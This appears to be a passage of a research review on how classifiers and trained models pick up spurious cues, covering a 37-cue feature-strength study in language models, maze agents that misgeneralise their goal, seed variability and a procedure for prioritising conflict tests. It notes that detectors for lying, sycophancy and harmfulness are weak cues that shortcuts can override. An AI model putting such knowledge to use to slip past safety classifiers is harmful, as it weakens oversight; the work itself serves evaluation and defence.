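R² is the share of the variation in the margins that the predictions explain. An R² of 0.74 leaves a typical error of about half the margins' standard deviation, so the forecasts are much more accurate for the winner than for the size of its lead. The last row shows how often triples of cues are transitive, meaning that A beats B, B beats C and A also beats C. If the winners were random, 75% of triples would be transitive.

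These results support the assumption that a cue's strength depends little on the cue it competes against. Simple flaws in the passages do not seem to explain the results. Predicting the winner from passage length scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, and predicting it from topic or paragraph layout scored 0.50. Predicting it from which words occur scored 0.67, but this is expected because cues such as Spanish and code change the vocabulary.

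The test does not show that anyone could predict the result for a new cue. Each cue in a missing pair had already been tested against up to 35 other rivals, and the fit used those results. A new cue has no strength until its first contest, which would give a rough estimate: a cue that loses by 2 nats to a rival with a strength of 5 has a strength of about 3. A stricter test would leave out every contest involving one cue and predict the results of those contests from something measured beforehand.

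The researchers also doubt the rigour of their work. A person designed the experiments, but AI systems carried out most of them, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The checks consisted mainly of reading the AI's reports, running an automated reviewer and confirming that the code reproduced a sample of the headline numbers. The researchers think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, and put the chance that the overall story is correct at around 80%.

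Their biggest concern is that an AI wrote the passages and they only spot-checked them. If the AI changed another property whenever it changed a cue, the measured strength would reflect both. For instance, one of their examples of extreme lying describes a sea that rises six kilometres every Tuesday and solitary waves exactly ninety metres tall. A classifier could recognise such a passage by its many exact figures rather than its lies, and numerical density is itself one of the 37 cues.

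### Other models and other training

Cruz and colleagues' results suggested that evaluators could measure cues on a small model and apply the measurements to a larger one. The feature-strength study gives stronger evidence for this. On a sample of 100 pairs, the ranking from probes on Qwen3-1.7B had a rank correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the rankings from four other models. The correlations were lower for fine-tuning.

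| Model | Parameters | Rank correlation with Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 7 billion | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 0.82 |

OLMo and Llama come from other developers, and OLMo was trained on a different collection of text, so the order is not specific to one model family. The largest model, which has 19 times as many parameters as the smallest, has the lowest figure, but the uncertainty is wide enough that this may not be a real trend. The researchers describe this check inconsistently, saying in one place that it covered all 37 cues and in another that it used an earlier list of 21.

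Changing the form of the question made little difference to which cue won. In a chat format, where a user's message contains the passage and the question, the winner was the same in 91 of 100 pairs. Most of the exceptions were near-ties or involved a planted random string. The winners were also largely the same when the labels were different letters or the model answered in free text.

Developers often train models on preferences, which are judgements about which of two responses is better. In *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), the model learns directly from these judgements. Alternatively, a separate *reward model* learns to score responses, and its scores guide later training. When a reward model was trained on preferences in which quality and style always went together, it followed the same ranking of cues as the classifiers.

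For DPO, the researchers trained the model to behave differently on the two classes, for example cheerfully on one and gloomily on the other, then tested it on the conflict passages. They scored how often its behaviour followed the cue that had won the labelling contest, from −1 (never) to +1 (always). DPO scored 0.80 and ordinary fine-tuning 0.81, so both followed that cue about 90% of the time. Three safety-related behaviours scored 0.83 (refusing a request), 0.60 (caution) and 0.56 (disclosure).

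These scores come from pairs of cues with clearly different strengths, so they provide little evidence about close contests. They do suggest that a ranking from classification experiments, which need little compute, can predict which cue will trigger a trained behaviour. This matters because developers usually train language models to produce responses rather than labels.

The researchers also put confounded examples in the prompt without changing any weights. The resulting order of cues had a rank correlation of about 0.63 with the order from fine-tuning, over 32 pairs. The margins were about one-sixth as large as with fine-tuning, and Qwen3-1.7B could barely classify passages this way.

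### A cheaper estimate from activations

Contests require training, but an evaluator can also measure how far a cue moves the frozen model's activations. The researchers averaged the activations for passages with each value of a cue and took the difference. They balanced the passages so that the rival cue cancelled out. The size of this difference predicted cue strengths well for probes and less well for fine-tuning.

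A short calculation explains the result for probes. Suppose that Spanish adds a vector a to a passage's averaged activations and English subtracts it, while code adds b and prose subtracts it. Relative to the midpoint, Spanish code then lies at a + b and English prose at −a − b. A linear probe that keeps its weights small separates the two classes roughly along the line between them, which has the direction a + b. Spanish prose lies at a − b, so its score along that line is:

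(a − b) · (a + b) = ‖a‖² − ‖b‖²

A positive score means that the probe follows language. If a has length 3 and b has length 2, the score is 9 − 4 = 5. The score is a difference between two numbers, one for each cue, as the strength model assumes. The squared length of a cue also appears in Yang and colleagues' formula for the first steps of training.

The fit for probes therefore follows mostly from how linear probes work. It is only approximate because real cues do not combine by simple addition. Fine-tuning is the more informative test because it can change how the model represents a passage. The accuracy of the prediction for fine-tuning depends on where the evaluator measures the activations. The table gives rank correlations with the fine-tuning strengths from Qwen3-1.7B.

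| Measurement | Averaged over the passage | Last token before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the activation difference in Qwen3-1.7B | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Probes on three other models | 0.65 to 0.71 | 0.86 to 0.89 |

Triggers account for much of the gap. If a planted word changed the activations only at its own position in a 150-token passage, averaging would shrink its effect by a factor of 150. But fine-tuning can make full use of the trigger, because a language model can attend to a single word anywhere in the text. The activations at the last token may already contain that information.

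The correlation of 0.85 suggests that activation differences might predict the contest results of new cues without running the contests. But the researchers compared more than one position on the same cues, and they have not reported testing the chosen position on held-out cues. Measuring the activation difference also requires conflict examples, as does measuring a cue's description length.

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, provide separate evidence that a frozen model's activations can predict the results of fine-tuning. They took relations a model had already learned, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary animal. The answer for Paris, which is in Europe, became "crab". They fine-tuned the model on some of the places without stating the rule, then tested whether it also answered "crab"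 for Munich.

Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze measured how accurately a linear probe could read the original relation. This accuracy predicted success on the new places and other subjects, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 across 70 relations in each of eleven models. It predicted success better than the model's ability to recall the original facts did. The probe was given only the 16 main directions of variation in the activations, so a relation could score well only if it showed up in those directions. This resembles the finding that cues that move the activations a long way are strong. The experiment did not set two cues against each other, so it supports the general method but not the ranking of cues.

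Most cues kept their rank when the researchers probed each layer of Qwen3-1.7B, but a few did not. Language was a strong cue in the early layers, fell sharply in the middle, and was strongest near the end. The cue of whether a passage argues for a position showed the opposite pattern. An evaluator who measured only a middle layer could therefore underestimate how readily a classifier would adopt language as a cue.

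### Where one number per cue fails

Reversing how two cues were paired usually didn't change which one the model learned, as would be expected if only strength mattered. In one exception, the model learned mood when trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, but learned confidence when trained to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones. Reversal also changed the winner when sycophancy competed with hedging or with parenthetical asides.

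No pair of strengths can represent such a result, because s_A − s_B has the same sign in both directions. The exceptions occurred almost only under fine-tuning, as expected, because the calculation for probes gives the same answer whichever way the cues are paired. Cues with similar directions in the activations were more likely to behave this way, but some did not, and the researchers found no reliable way to predict which pairs would. A forecast for two related cues should therefore come from a contest with the same pairing as the real training set.

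When two cues were similar in strength, the model used neither in about 40% of fine-tuning runs and gave the same letter for almost every passage. Other runs on the same data sometimes differed in which cue they adopted. A forecast for a close pair therefore has to allow for either cue winning or for training failing altogether.

A margin of zero can mean that a model gives both cues equal weight or that it has learned nothing. For example, a classifier that answers X with 99% probability whatever it reads scores 4.6 nats towards language on Spanish prose and 4.6 nats towards code on English code, so its margin is zero. Its accuracy on ordinary passages would reveal the failure, because the constant answer is right only half the time.

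The researchers also tried six correlated cues at once. Probes and fine-tuning then agreed less, and how much less depended on the layer probed. They conclude that the ranking from pairs does not carry over straightforwardly to many cues. This seriously limits forecasting, since real training data usually contain more than two cues that fit the labels.

### Lying and sycophancy at two model sizes

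The strongest cues included leetspeak and the language of the passage, which affect nearly every word. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. In Qwen3-1.7B, lying and sycophancy stayed near the bottom in every layer, so probing a different layer would not have raised their rank much.

This order is consistent with the preference for simple cues in image networks. A model can recognise Spanish from a few words, but to recognise a lie it has to compare the claim with what it knows about the world. If this explains the order, cues that depend on this knowledge should become stronger in models that know more.

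The researchers tested this by repeating the contests for these cues on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. Under fine-tuning, all the safety-related cues became stronger. Harmfulness gained a good deal and became more competitive with other cues, while lying, sycophancy and the rest gained less and mostly remained weak. Probes showed smaller gains. The larger model is also from a newer generation, so size may not be the only reason for the change.

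Figures from a small model may therefore be wrong for particular cues in a larger one, even when the overall ranking is similar. With a rank correlation of 0.82, one cue can still move several places.

*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found that versions of the language model Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters all picked up accidental correlations from the same fine-tuning examples, such as giving shorter answers in Malay and Indonesian. The smallest model followed these correlations most consistently, but there was no clear pattern across the three sizes. The correlations did not compete with an intended cue in a controlled contest, so the comparison shows only that larger models still learn accidental cues.

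### What moved the choice

Telling the model which cue to use often worked under fine-tuning. For numerical density, for example, the researchers told the model to classify the passage by how many specific figures it contained and to ignore everything else. They compared the result with that of a neutral instruction of the same form. In the large majority of the 1,326 combinations of a cue pair and a named cue, the margin moved towards the named cue. Some of the strongest cues did worse when named, perhaps because they had little left to gain. In Qwen3.6-27B, naming the cue worked well even for lying.

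Naming hardly affected the passage-averaged probe, although the instruction came before the passage and could have influenced how the model processed it. The instruction seems to change the model's answer more than its representation of the text. An evaluator who forecasts from the frozen model's averaged activations would therefore miss the effect of a clear instruction in the fine-tuning data.

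Making the losing cue more extreme produced a similar pattern. For lying, for example, the researchers made every sentence an outrageous falsehood. Under fine-tuning, this moved the margin by an average of 3.7 nats across all cues and contests, and by 6.7 nats in near-ties. The winner changed in 58% of near-ties but in no decisive contests. For probes, the margin moved by an average of only 0.22 nats, and the winner changed in one of 663 contests.

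The most direct remedy is to break the confounding with *counterexamples*, which are training passages where the cues disagree and the label follows the weaker one. The researchers found that the number of counterexamples mattered, not their share of the training set. This fits the two-part description-length rule, because if a predictor follows only the stronger cue, correcting each exception adds to the description length. The table gives the approximate total added.

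| Training examples | Counterexamples | Cost of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 (1%) | 162 bits |
| 20,000 | 20 (0.1%) | 228 bits |
| 20,000 | 200 (1%) | 1,616 bits |

Increasing the rest of the data tenfold changes the cost by a factor of only 1.4 if the number of counterexamples stays at 20, but multiplies it by ten if counterexamples stay at 1% of the data.

The researchers also added all the passages of a third kind to the training set and tested on the fourth. If code is the intended cue, the third kind could be Spanish prose, labelled Y like the English prose. Language alone then gives the wrong label for one of the three kinds. Adding the third kind moved nearly every margin towards the intended cue, by 10 to 20 nats, and the classifier labelled the fourth kind correctly in 69% of cases.

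It failed systematically when the stronger cue had led by more than about 12.7 nats (odds of over 300,000 to 1). A shift of 15 nats can reverse a lead of 8 but not one of 18. Most of the failures involved lying and other safety-related cues, because they started far behind.

More than one rule also fits all three kinds of passage. One is "X if the passage contains code". Another is "X if the passage is in Spanish and contains code", which mislabels English passages with code, the only kind left for the test. A classifier that fails the test may have learned this combined rule rather than ignored the intended cue. When the rival was leetspeak, adding the third kind of passage barely changed the margin.

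## How random seeds and training settings change the winner

Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a diagonal yellow line, placed at random so that its position gave no clue. They then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding cases in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time in a sample of 102. They report that this behaviour was consistent across several seeds. A much larger set of runs later showed that "colour over shape" is a poor description of what such agents learn, although this result had looked like another case of it.

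### Which colour channel the agent uses

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents on variants of this task. They first found a flaw in the original test. It shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent sees it. In a sample of 100 mazes, this erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time, so some of the apparent preference for the gem may have come from mazes where the agent could not see the line.

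They built a simpler five-by-five maze with no dead ends, clearly visible objects and pure colours. Training an agent took 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. In most conditions, they trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which set the initial weights and the training mazes. They tested every agent in the same 1,000 new mazes.

Reaching either object ended the test, so an agent could "choose" one object just by stepping on it on the way to the other. To measure how often this happens, Ramanauskas and Şimşek made one object invisible. Agents heading for the yellow line still hit the invisible object first about 20% of the time. An agent that always heads for the gem would therefore reach it first in only about 80% of mazes, so the researchers treated 80% as a full preference.

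They also recorded how many steps each agent took to reach an object. A trained agent needs about 4 steps and a random agent about 96, so a high average shows that the agent can no longer navigate.

Given a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. The training had not changed, so a ranking of colour and shape cannot explain the difference.

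The way the agent receives colour explains this. Each pixel is three numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue.

| Object | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |

Suppose an agent has learned to find the yellow line using only the green channel. On a black background, where all three channels are 0, it cannot see a red line, so it goes to the gem and appears to follow colour. A green line looks identical to the training goal, while the gem has the wrong shape, so the agent goes to the line and appears to follow shape. An agent that uses only the red channel does the opposite in both tests. Both channels work equally well in training, and the seed helps determine which one an agent uses.

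The mazes in the first experiments had textured backgrounds whose colours were unevenly spread over the three channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek think this is why the red line gave more uniform results than the green one. When they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds, the results for the two lines were much more alike. When agents had to choose directly between a red and a green line, roughly equal numbers preferred each, and many had no strong preference.

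The choice between the green line and the red line measures which colour channel an agent relies on, since both objects have the same shape. Across the 100 agents, preference between the two lines explained 56% of the variation in how often they chose the yellow gem over the red line (R² = 0.56). Channel use accounts for much of the apparent preference for colour or shape, but not all of it. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. An agent using only the green channel would have chosen the gem, so this one had probably learned something about shape as well.

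Another result does not fit the explanation. Agents trained to reach a red line on a black background can see it in only one color channel, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected them to behave alike. When tested with a yellow line and a red gem, the agents split about evenly between the two. This may be because no goal in training contained green, so their response to the green in the yellow line depended largely on their random initial weights.

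In Brown and Young's own mazes, agents generally followed the shape of their training goal more than its colour, the opposite of "colour over shape". An evaluator who generalised from either set of mazes would have mispredicted the result in the other.

### Rare agents and the number of runs needed to see them

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three colour channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Two others seemed to ignore blue, since they did not prefer the white line to a yellow one. Another did worse than a random agent when both lines had only one colour channel.

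The researchers searched thousands of measurements for unusual agents, so finding some is unsurprising. But measurement error cannot explain a strong preference, because testing an agent on 1,000 mazes measures its rate of choice to within about 3 percentage points. The frequency of such agents is much less certain, since one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000.

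If a behaviour occurs in a fraction p of runs, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once is:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Frequency of the behaviour | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 500 | 1,497 |

By the same formula, a few matching runs cannot rule out frequent exceptions. The order of cues on DSprites was the same for all ten seeds, but that result is compatible, at the 95% level, with a different order in up to 26% of runs. For three matching runs, a common number in studies of language models, the upper limit is 63%.

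### Underspecification

The maze agents are an example of underspecification, in which training can return many equally good models. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate it with a model of an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. A growth rate of 0.2 per day is consistent with both β = 0.3, D = 10 and β = 0.7, D = 2. But the predicted share of the population infected at the peak is 30% with the first pair of values and only 4.5% with the second. Since both pairs fit the early data equally well, the forecast depends on arbitrary choices such as the value of D at which the fitting procedure starts.

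D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural failure, in which the spurious cue improves predictions on the training data. Retraining after a structural failure should give a model with the same defect, while retraining an underspecified model may give one that behaves differently. Every run on DSprites favoured colour, however, so a tie between two cues does not always make the outcome vary.

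Fifty copies of ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet with different random seeds, averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's ordinary accuracy did not reliably predict how well it did on the distorted images.

Their language experiment is closer to a case where cues compete. They pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well, scoring between 0.87 and 0.90. They then measured how much more similar each model rated a sentence about someone in a given profession to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking". The correlation between this difference and the share of women in the profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models. Some models therefore relied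 on a gender stereotype much more than others, and both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed contributed to the variation.

### Seeds in larger models

Larger language models trained with different seeds make more similar predictions on ordinary text than smaller ones do. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models become more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never do. Predictions were less similar for rare words than for common ones. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters, and reports highly consistent training apart from some outlier runs.

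A consistent effect on the average score can hide variation in particular behaviours. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model three times, with and without preliminary training on artificial strings of brackets. The preliminary training raised the average score by 1.7 to 1.9 points, but its effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9.

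*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a sharper contrast between stable and variable results in a 35-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to reason in Greek. The model reasoned in Greek in all three runs, and the length of its reasoning barely changed. But its accuracy varied by 7.7 points, more than any change to the data or training recipe had produced, and the share of questions on which it failed to answer in the required form ranged from 3% to 41%.

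In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) set two equally predictive cues against each other, which none of these experiments did. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. For "The unicorn that can sing does move", the correct rule moves the main auxiliary verb and gives "Does the unicorn that can sing move?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Can the unicorn that sing does move?" Both rules fitted every question in the training data. The researchers varied how many of the other training sentences had a structure that encourages the correct rule, and trained 80 models for each setting.

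When 90% of those sentences favored the correct rule, three-layer models scored around 70% on the conflict test and mostly mixed the rules. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models applied one rule more consistently, but the seed still affected which rule they applied. Some models followed the simpler rule even when all the sentences favored the correct one.

More capacity did remove a different kind of difference between training runs. Zhao and colleagues reset the top layer of two pretrained Qwen2.5 models and trained 80 copies of each on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, only some copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model learned the answer format, while all copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model did. The experiment tested whether models acquired a skill, so it does not show that larger models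 agree on which of two cues to use.

### Learning rate and other settings

Developers also choose settings such as the *learning rate*, which determines the size of each training step. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that larger learning rates generally reduce reliance on spurious cues. They trained networks on images in which the spurious cue usually predicted the label, and tested them on images in which it no longer did. The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy across the learning rates they tried.

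| Intended cue and spurious cue | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit shape and digit colour | Fully connected | 73% | 76% |
| Digit shape and digit colour | ResNet50 | 56% | 86% |
| Dim digit and bright digit | Fully connected | 69% | 72% |
| Dim digit and bright digit | ResNet50 | 42% | 96% |

The effect was much larger in ResNet50 than in the fully connected network. For a pretrained transformer classifying celebrity photographs, accuracy on the worst-performing group ranged from 41% to 48%.

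Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to confident mistakes. Early in training, the network relies on the spurious cue and misclassifies examples in which the cues conflict. A large learning rate makes the network's outputs grow quickly, so it becomes confident in these wrong answers. The cross-entropy loss penalises confident mistakes heavily.

As in gradient starvation, the training signal from an example is 1 / (1 + e^m), and m is negative for a wrong answer. With two classes and conflicts in 2.5% of examples, the share of the total signal that comes from those examples depends on the size of the outputs:

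| Size of m | Signal per agreeing example | Signal per conflicting example | Share from conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 6.5% |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 79% |

At small learning rates, the network can gradually memorise the conflicting examples and keep using the spurious cue. The networks whose loss was most dominated by these examples at some point in training were also the most accurate on the test, which supports this explanation.

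The mechanism needs some training examples in which the cues conflict, and these made up 2.5% or 10% of images in the main datasets. A fully confounded training set would produce no confident mistakes to correct, so these results give no reason to expect a larger learning rate to favour the intended cue there. Even when some examples conflict, tuning does not always help. Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of settings, and their networks still relied on the linear cue.

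Some settings have opposite effects in different networks. Li and colleagues trained transformers on a task where they could either count parentheses or check their nesting. Transformers with one layer never learned nesting, while those with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the seed and other settings. *Weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, made counting more common in networks with one or three layers but nesting more common in those with two. It is therefore hard to say which rule is "simpler" without specifying the network and how it was trained.

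Swapping the order of training stages could also change an agent's final preferences considerably. Brown and Young trained some agents to reach one object and then another. If the two objects shared a colour or shape, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for the shared property and weakened its learning of the new property.

### Measuring simplicity bias in trained models

An evaluator could try to measure how strongly a particular model favours simple cues. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, do this for CLIP, a family of models pretrained to match images with captions. They separate each image into low frequencies, which carry gradual changes in brightness and colour, and high frequencies, which carry fine detail. They gradually blend one frequency band from a second image into the first and add up the changes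 in the model's output. The measure is:

simplicity bias = (sensitivity to low frequencies) / (sensitivity to high frequencies)

After fine-tuning on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the ratio was 0.57 for ResNet-101, 1.59 for ResNet-50 and 3.18 for a vision transformer. Before fine-tuning, the ratios calculated from the models' sensitivities on the same dataset were 1.12 for ResNet-101 and 0.82 for ResNet-50. Fine-tuning therefore reversed the order of the two ResNets, so measuring the pretrained models would have been a poor guide to the fine-tuned ones.

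The best amount of simplicity bias also depended on the task. Chang and colleagues strengthened the bias of the ResNets by making their hidden units respond more smoothly. A fairly strong adjustment gave the best average accuracy on CIFAR-10 and related test sets, while a milder one was best for wildlife photographs. The vision transformer, which already had the strongest bias, did best on the wildlife photographs when they weakened that bias. They did not run conflict tests, so it is still unknown whether a model with a higher ratio is more likely to adopt a broad patch of colour over a fine texture, for example.

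### The average run and the deployed model

An accurate forecast for a training procedure can still be wrong about the model a developer deploys. If 90% of runs adopt colour, "90% colour" is a correct forecast for the procedure, but one run in ten will follow another cue. The developer usually deploys a single run, and every copy of that model shares its preference, so releasing many copies does not average out the risk.

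A forecast of average reliance on a cue may not describe any individual model. For example, if 80% of models score 100% on a conflict test and the rest score 0%, the average is 80%. Zhao and colleagues' six-layer models had this kind of split. When two cues were nearly tied in language models, the winner also sometimes differed between runs. An evaluator should therefore forecast the distribution of results across runs, not just the average.

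Other effects vary in size between runs but not in direction. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that harmfulness increased in all five fine-tuning runs of each of four models, although the scores varied. A prediction that fine-tuning would make these models more harmful would have been right for every run, even if it got the size of the increase wrong.

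Measuring how much training runs differ requires repeating the training. Testing one agent in 100,000 mazes would measure its preference very precisely but reveal almost nothing about an agent from another run. Because repeating the training costs more than further testing, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a study of training meant to shape a model's values, relies mostly on single models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons across several seeds are rare for large models.

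If a model has already been trained, data on its choices or internal activity can replace some of the missing runs. Brown and Young scored each object using one agent's choices in three-quarters of the test pairs. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Li and colleagues predicted each network's rule from its internal activity. They looked for parts of the network whose attention to a position in the string depended on whether more parentheses had closed than opened by that point. Networks that showed this pattern on ordinary strings usually followed the nesting rule on conflict strings, and checking for the pattern improved the predictions even when the network's depth and other settings were known.

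## Using cue predictions to decide what to test

Evaluators can use forecasts to decide which conflict tests to build first. The procedure would be:

1. List the candidate cues.
2. Count the training examples in which each candidate and the intended cue predict different labels.
3. Estimate the availability of every cue from earlier contests, description lengths or activation differences.
4. Build conflict tests first for the cues that rarely disagree with the intended cue and are stronger than it or close to it.
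5. Repeat the steps whenever developers change the data or the training method.

Step 2 requires labels for each cue but no new inputs, and a short program or a language model can often supply the labels. The table below gives an invented example of how the two estimates combine for a sycophancy classifier trained on 2,000 replies.

| Candidate cue | Replies where it disagrees with the intended cue | Estimated lead over the intended cue | Order of testing |
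|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional wording | 0 | 8 nats | 1 |
| User is seeking validation | 0 | 1 nat | 2 |
| Confident wording | 0 | −1 nat | 3 |
| Many exact numbers | 60 | 6 nats | 4 |
| Spanish | 960 | 15 nats | 5 |

Spanish is the strongest cue but should be tested last, because a classifier that followed it would get almost half the training labels wrong. Confident wording is slightly weaker than the intended cue, but the gap is smaller than the likely error in the estimate, so it still needs an early test. The 60 replies in which numbers and sycophancy don't occur together make the network less likely to use numbers as a shortcut, but it could still do so and memorise those replies as exceptions.

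### A list of 37 cues

Suppose the evaluator has 37 cues, as in *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, and one of them is the intended cue. There are 37 × 36 / 2 = 666 possible pairs, but only 36 include the intended cue. Placing all 37 cues on one scale also takes at least 36 contests, because each contest can link at most one new cue to those already on the scale.

For a single classifier, building the scale therefore takes 36 contests, as many as testing the 36 rivals directly. As with description lengths, the scale reduces testing only when it is reused. If each of the 37 cues is the intended one in some project, the same 36 contests can be used to forecast the other 630 pairs.

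The choice of contests affects the accuracy of the scale. Suppose every measured margin has an independent error of typical size e. If the evaluator links the cues in a chain, the estimated gap between the two ends is the sum of 36 margins and has an error of √36 × e = 6e. If every contest includes the same reference cue, any two other cues are two contests apart, and the estimated gap between them has an error of √2 × e, or about 1.4e. Even this scale would probably be less accurate than the one in the feature-strength study, which used nearly all the other contests to predict each missing pair.

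The ranking shortens the list more when the intended cue ranks high. If the intended cue is fifth, four cues are stronger and perhaps a few others are about as strong. Lying and sycophancy were near the bottom of the study's ranking, so a detector for either would have about 30 stronger cues to consider. The ranking alone would hardly shorten the list for these detectors, and the evaluator would have to rely on step 2 to remove cues that often disagree with the intended one.

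### How errors add up

The strengths predicted the winner in 92.4% of fine-tuning contests. If errors were independent, the chance of ten correct calls in a row would be:

0.924^10 ≈ 0.45

For all 36 rivals of one intended cue, the chance would be about 6%, and the evaluator should expect two or three wrong calls.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because all these calls use the same estimate of the intended cue's strength. If that estimate is 2 nats too high, every rival that is stronger by less than 2 nats will look weaker. Errors are also more likely when two cues are close in strength, so ten calls between widely separated cues should all be right more than 45% of the time. If each call has a 7.6% chance of being wrong and the errors can be related in any way, the chance that all ten are correct could be from 24% to 92.4%.

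Errors shared across cue predictions matter more for safety than independent ones because they could cause testers to miss several shortcuts at once. Testing cues ranked just below the intended one, as well as those above it, offers some protection.

### The case for a shorter list

Most of the evidence for narrowing the set of cues to test comes from the feature-strength study, because its order of cues was consistent, easy to measure and similar across models. In Scimeca and colleagues' image experiments, the remaining cues also kept their order when the top cue was removed. An evaluator could therefore measure a ranking once and reuse it.

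Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, makes a theoretical argument that developers need not deal with every shortcut. In a simplified linear model, each cue has a strength and votes for the label it indicates. The classifier is right on every combination of cues, as long as the intended cue itself points to the right label, if and only if:

strength of the intended cue > sum of the strengths of the remaining spurious cues

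Fixing spurious cues from strongest to weakest requires the fewest fixes, and the fixing can stop once the strengths of the remaining spurious cues add up to less than the strength of the intended cue. If the training data are noiseless and training finds the widest-margin boundary, a cue's strength is the square of its length in the input.

Other researchers rank their findings because there are too many to check. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) examines networks that first predict concepts people can understand, such as "dark skin", and then use those concepts to predict the label. It groups a network's errors by the concepts involved. A group ranks higher if its members receive the same wrong label and resemble each other, and very small groups rank lower. This ranking saves analysts time, but it does not account for how harmful an error is. It also requires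 a set of errors, and ordinary validation data from a fully confounded collection might contain none.

### Why critics do not trust the list

The ranking itself can fail to predict which cue a model uses. When two cues are nearly tied, the winner can change between runs, or the model may use neither. A ranking also cannot predict rare outliers, such as the one maze agent in 512 with an unusual colour preference. Supporters of narrowing can reply that nearly tied cues should be among the first tested, and that conflict tests on the deployed model show which cue it uses. These replies apply only to cues that the evaluator tests.

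Another objection is that a cue's strength changes with the data and the model. *UNMASK* studied models trained to decide whether one sentence implies another, and found ten surface patterns, such as negation and shared words, that correlated with the labels. Editing the patterns out of the text showed that BERT relied on nine of them, while RoBERTa, a similar model with better pretraining, relied on six. One pattern multiplied the odds of a label by ten, yet neither model used it. So correlation in the data is not enough to predict which patterns a model will rely on, and another model may not use the same shortcuts.

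One reply is that the feature-strength rankings transferred fairly well between models, so *UNMASK*'s result may reflect particular cues rather than a general failure. Both findings can hold, because a rank correlation of 0.82 to 0.92 still allows several cues to move past the intended one. An evaluator needs to know which cues those are. Measuring the strengths again on each new model would answer the objection, but it would take much of the effort that prediction was meant to save.

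### Weak cues that win together

Pairwise rankings are also little help in predicting how cues act together. Suppose an intended cue has length 3 and three spurious cues each have length 2. By Alavi's rule their strengths are 9, 4, 4 and 4, so the intended cue is stronger than each spurious cue on its own. The table shows what happens when one or more of the spurious cues point to the wrong label.

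| Spurious cues in conflict | Total vote for the right label | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 21 | Right |
| One | 9 + 4 + 4 − 4 = 13 | Right |
| Two | 9 + 4 − 4 − 4 = 5 | Right |
| Three | 9 − 4 − 4 − 4 = −3 | Wrong |

An evaluator who skipped every cue weaker than the intended one would skip all three and miss the failure. Testing the cues one at a time would also miss it, because the other two would still support the right answer. Removing just one spurious cue would fix the failure, since the remaining two add up to 8.

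Alavi found a similar effect in an image network trained on pictures with eight planted shortcuts. Randomising one shortcut rarely changed the network's answer, and a test that counted changed answers detected none of the shortcuts in three of five runs. A test that measured changes in the network's scores detected all eight. Evaluators should therefore record scores as well as answers, and include some tests in which several cues conflict with the intended cue at once.

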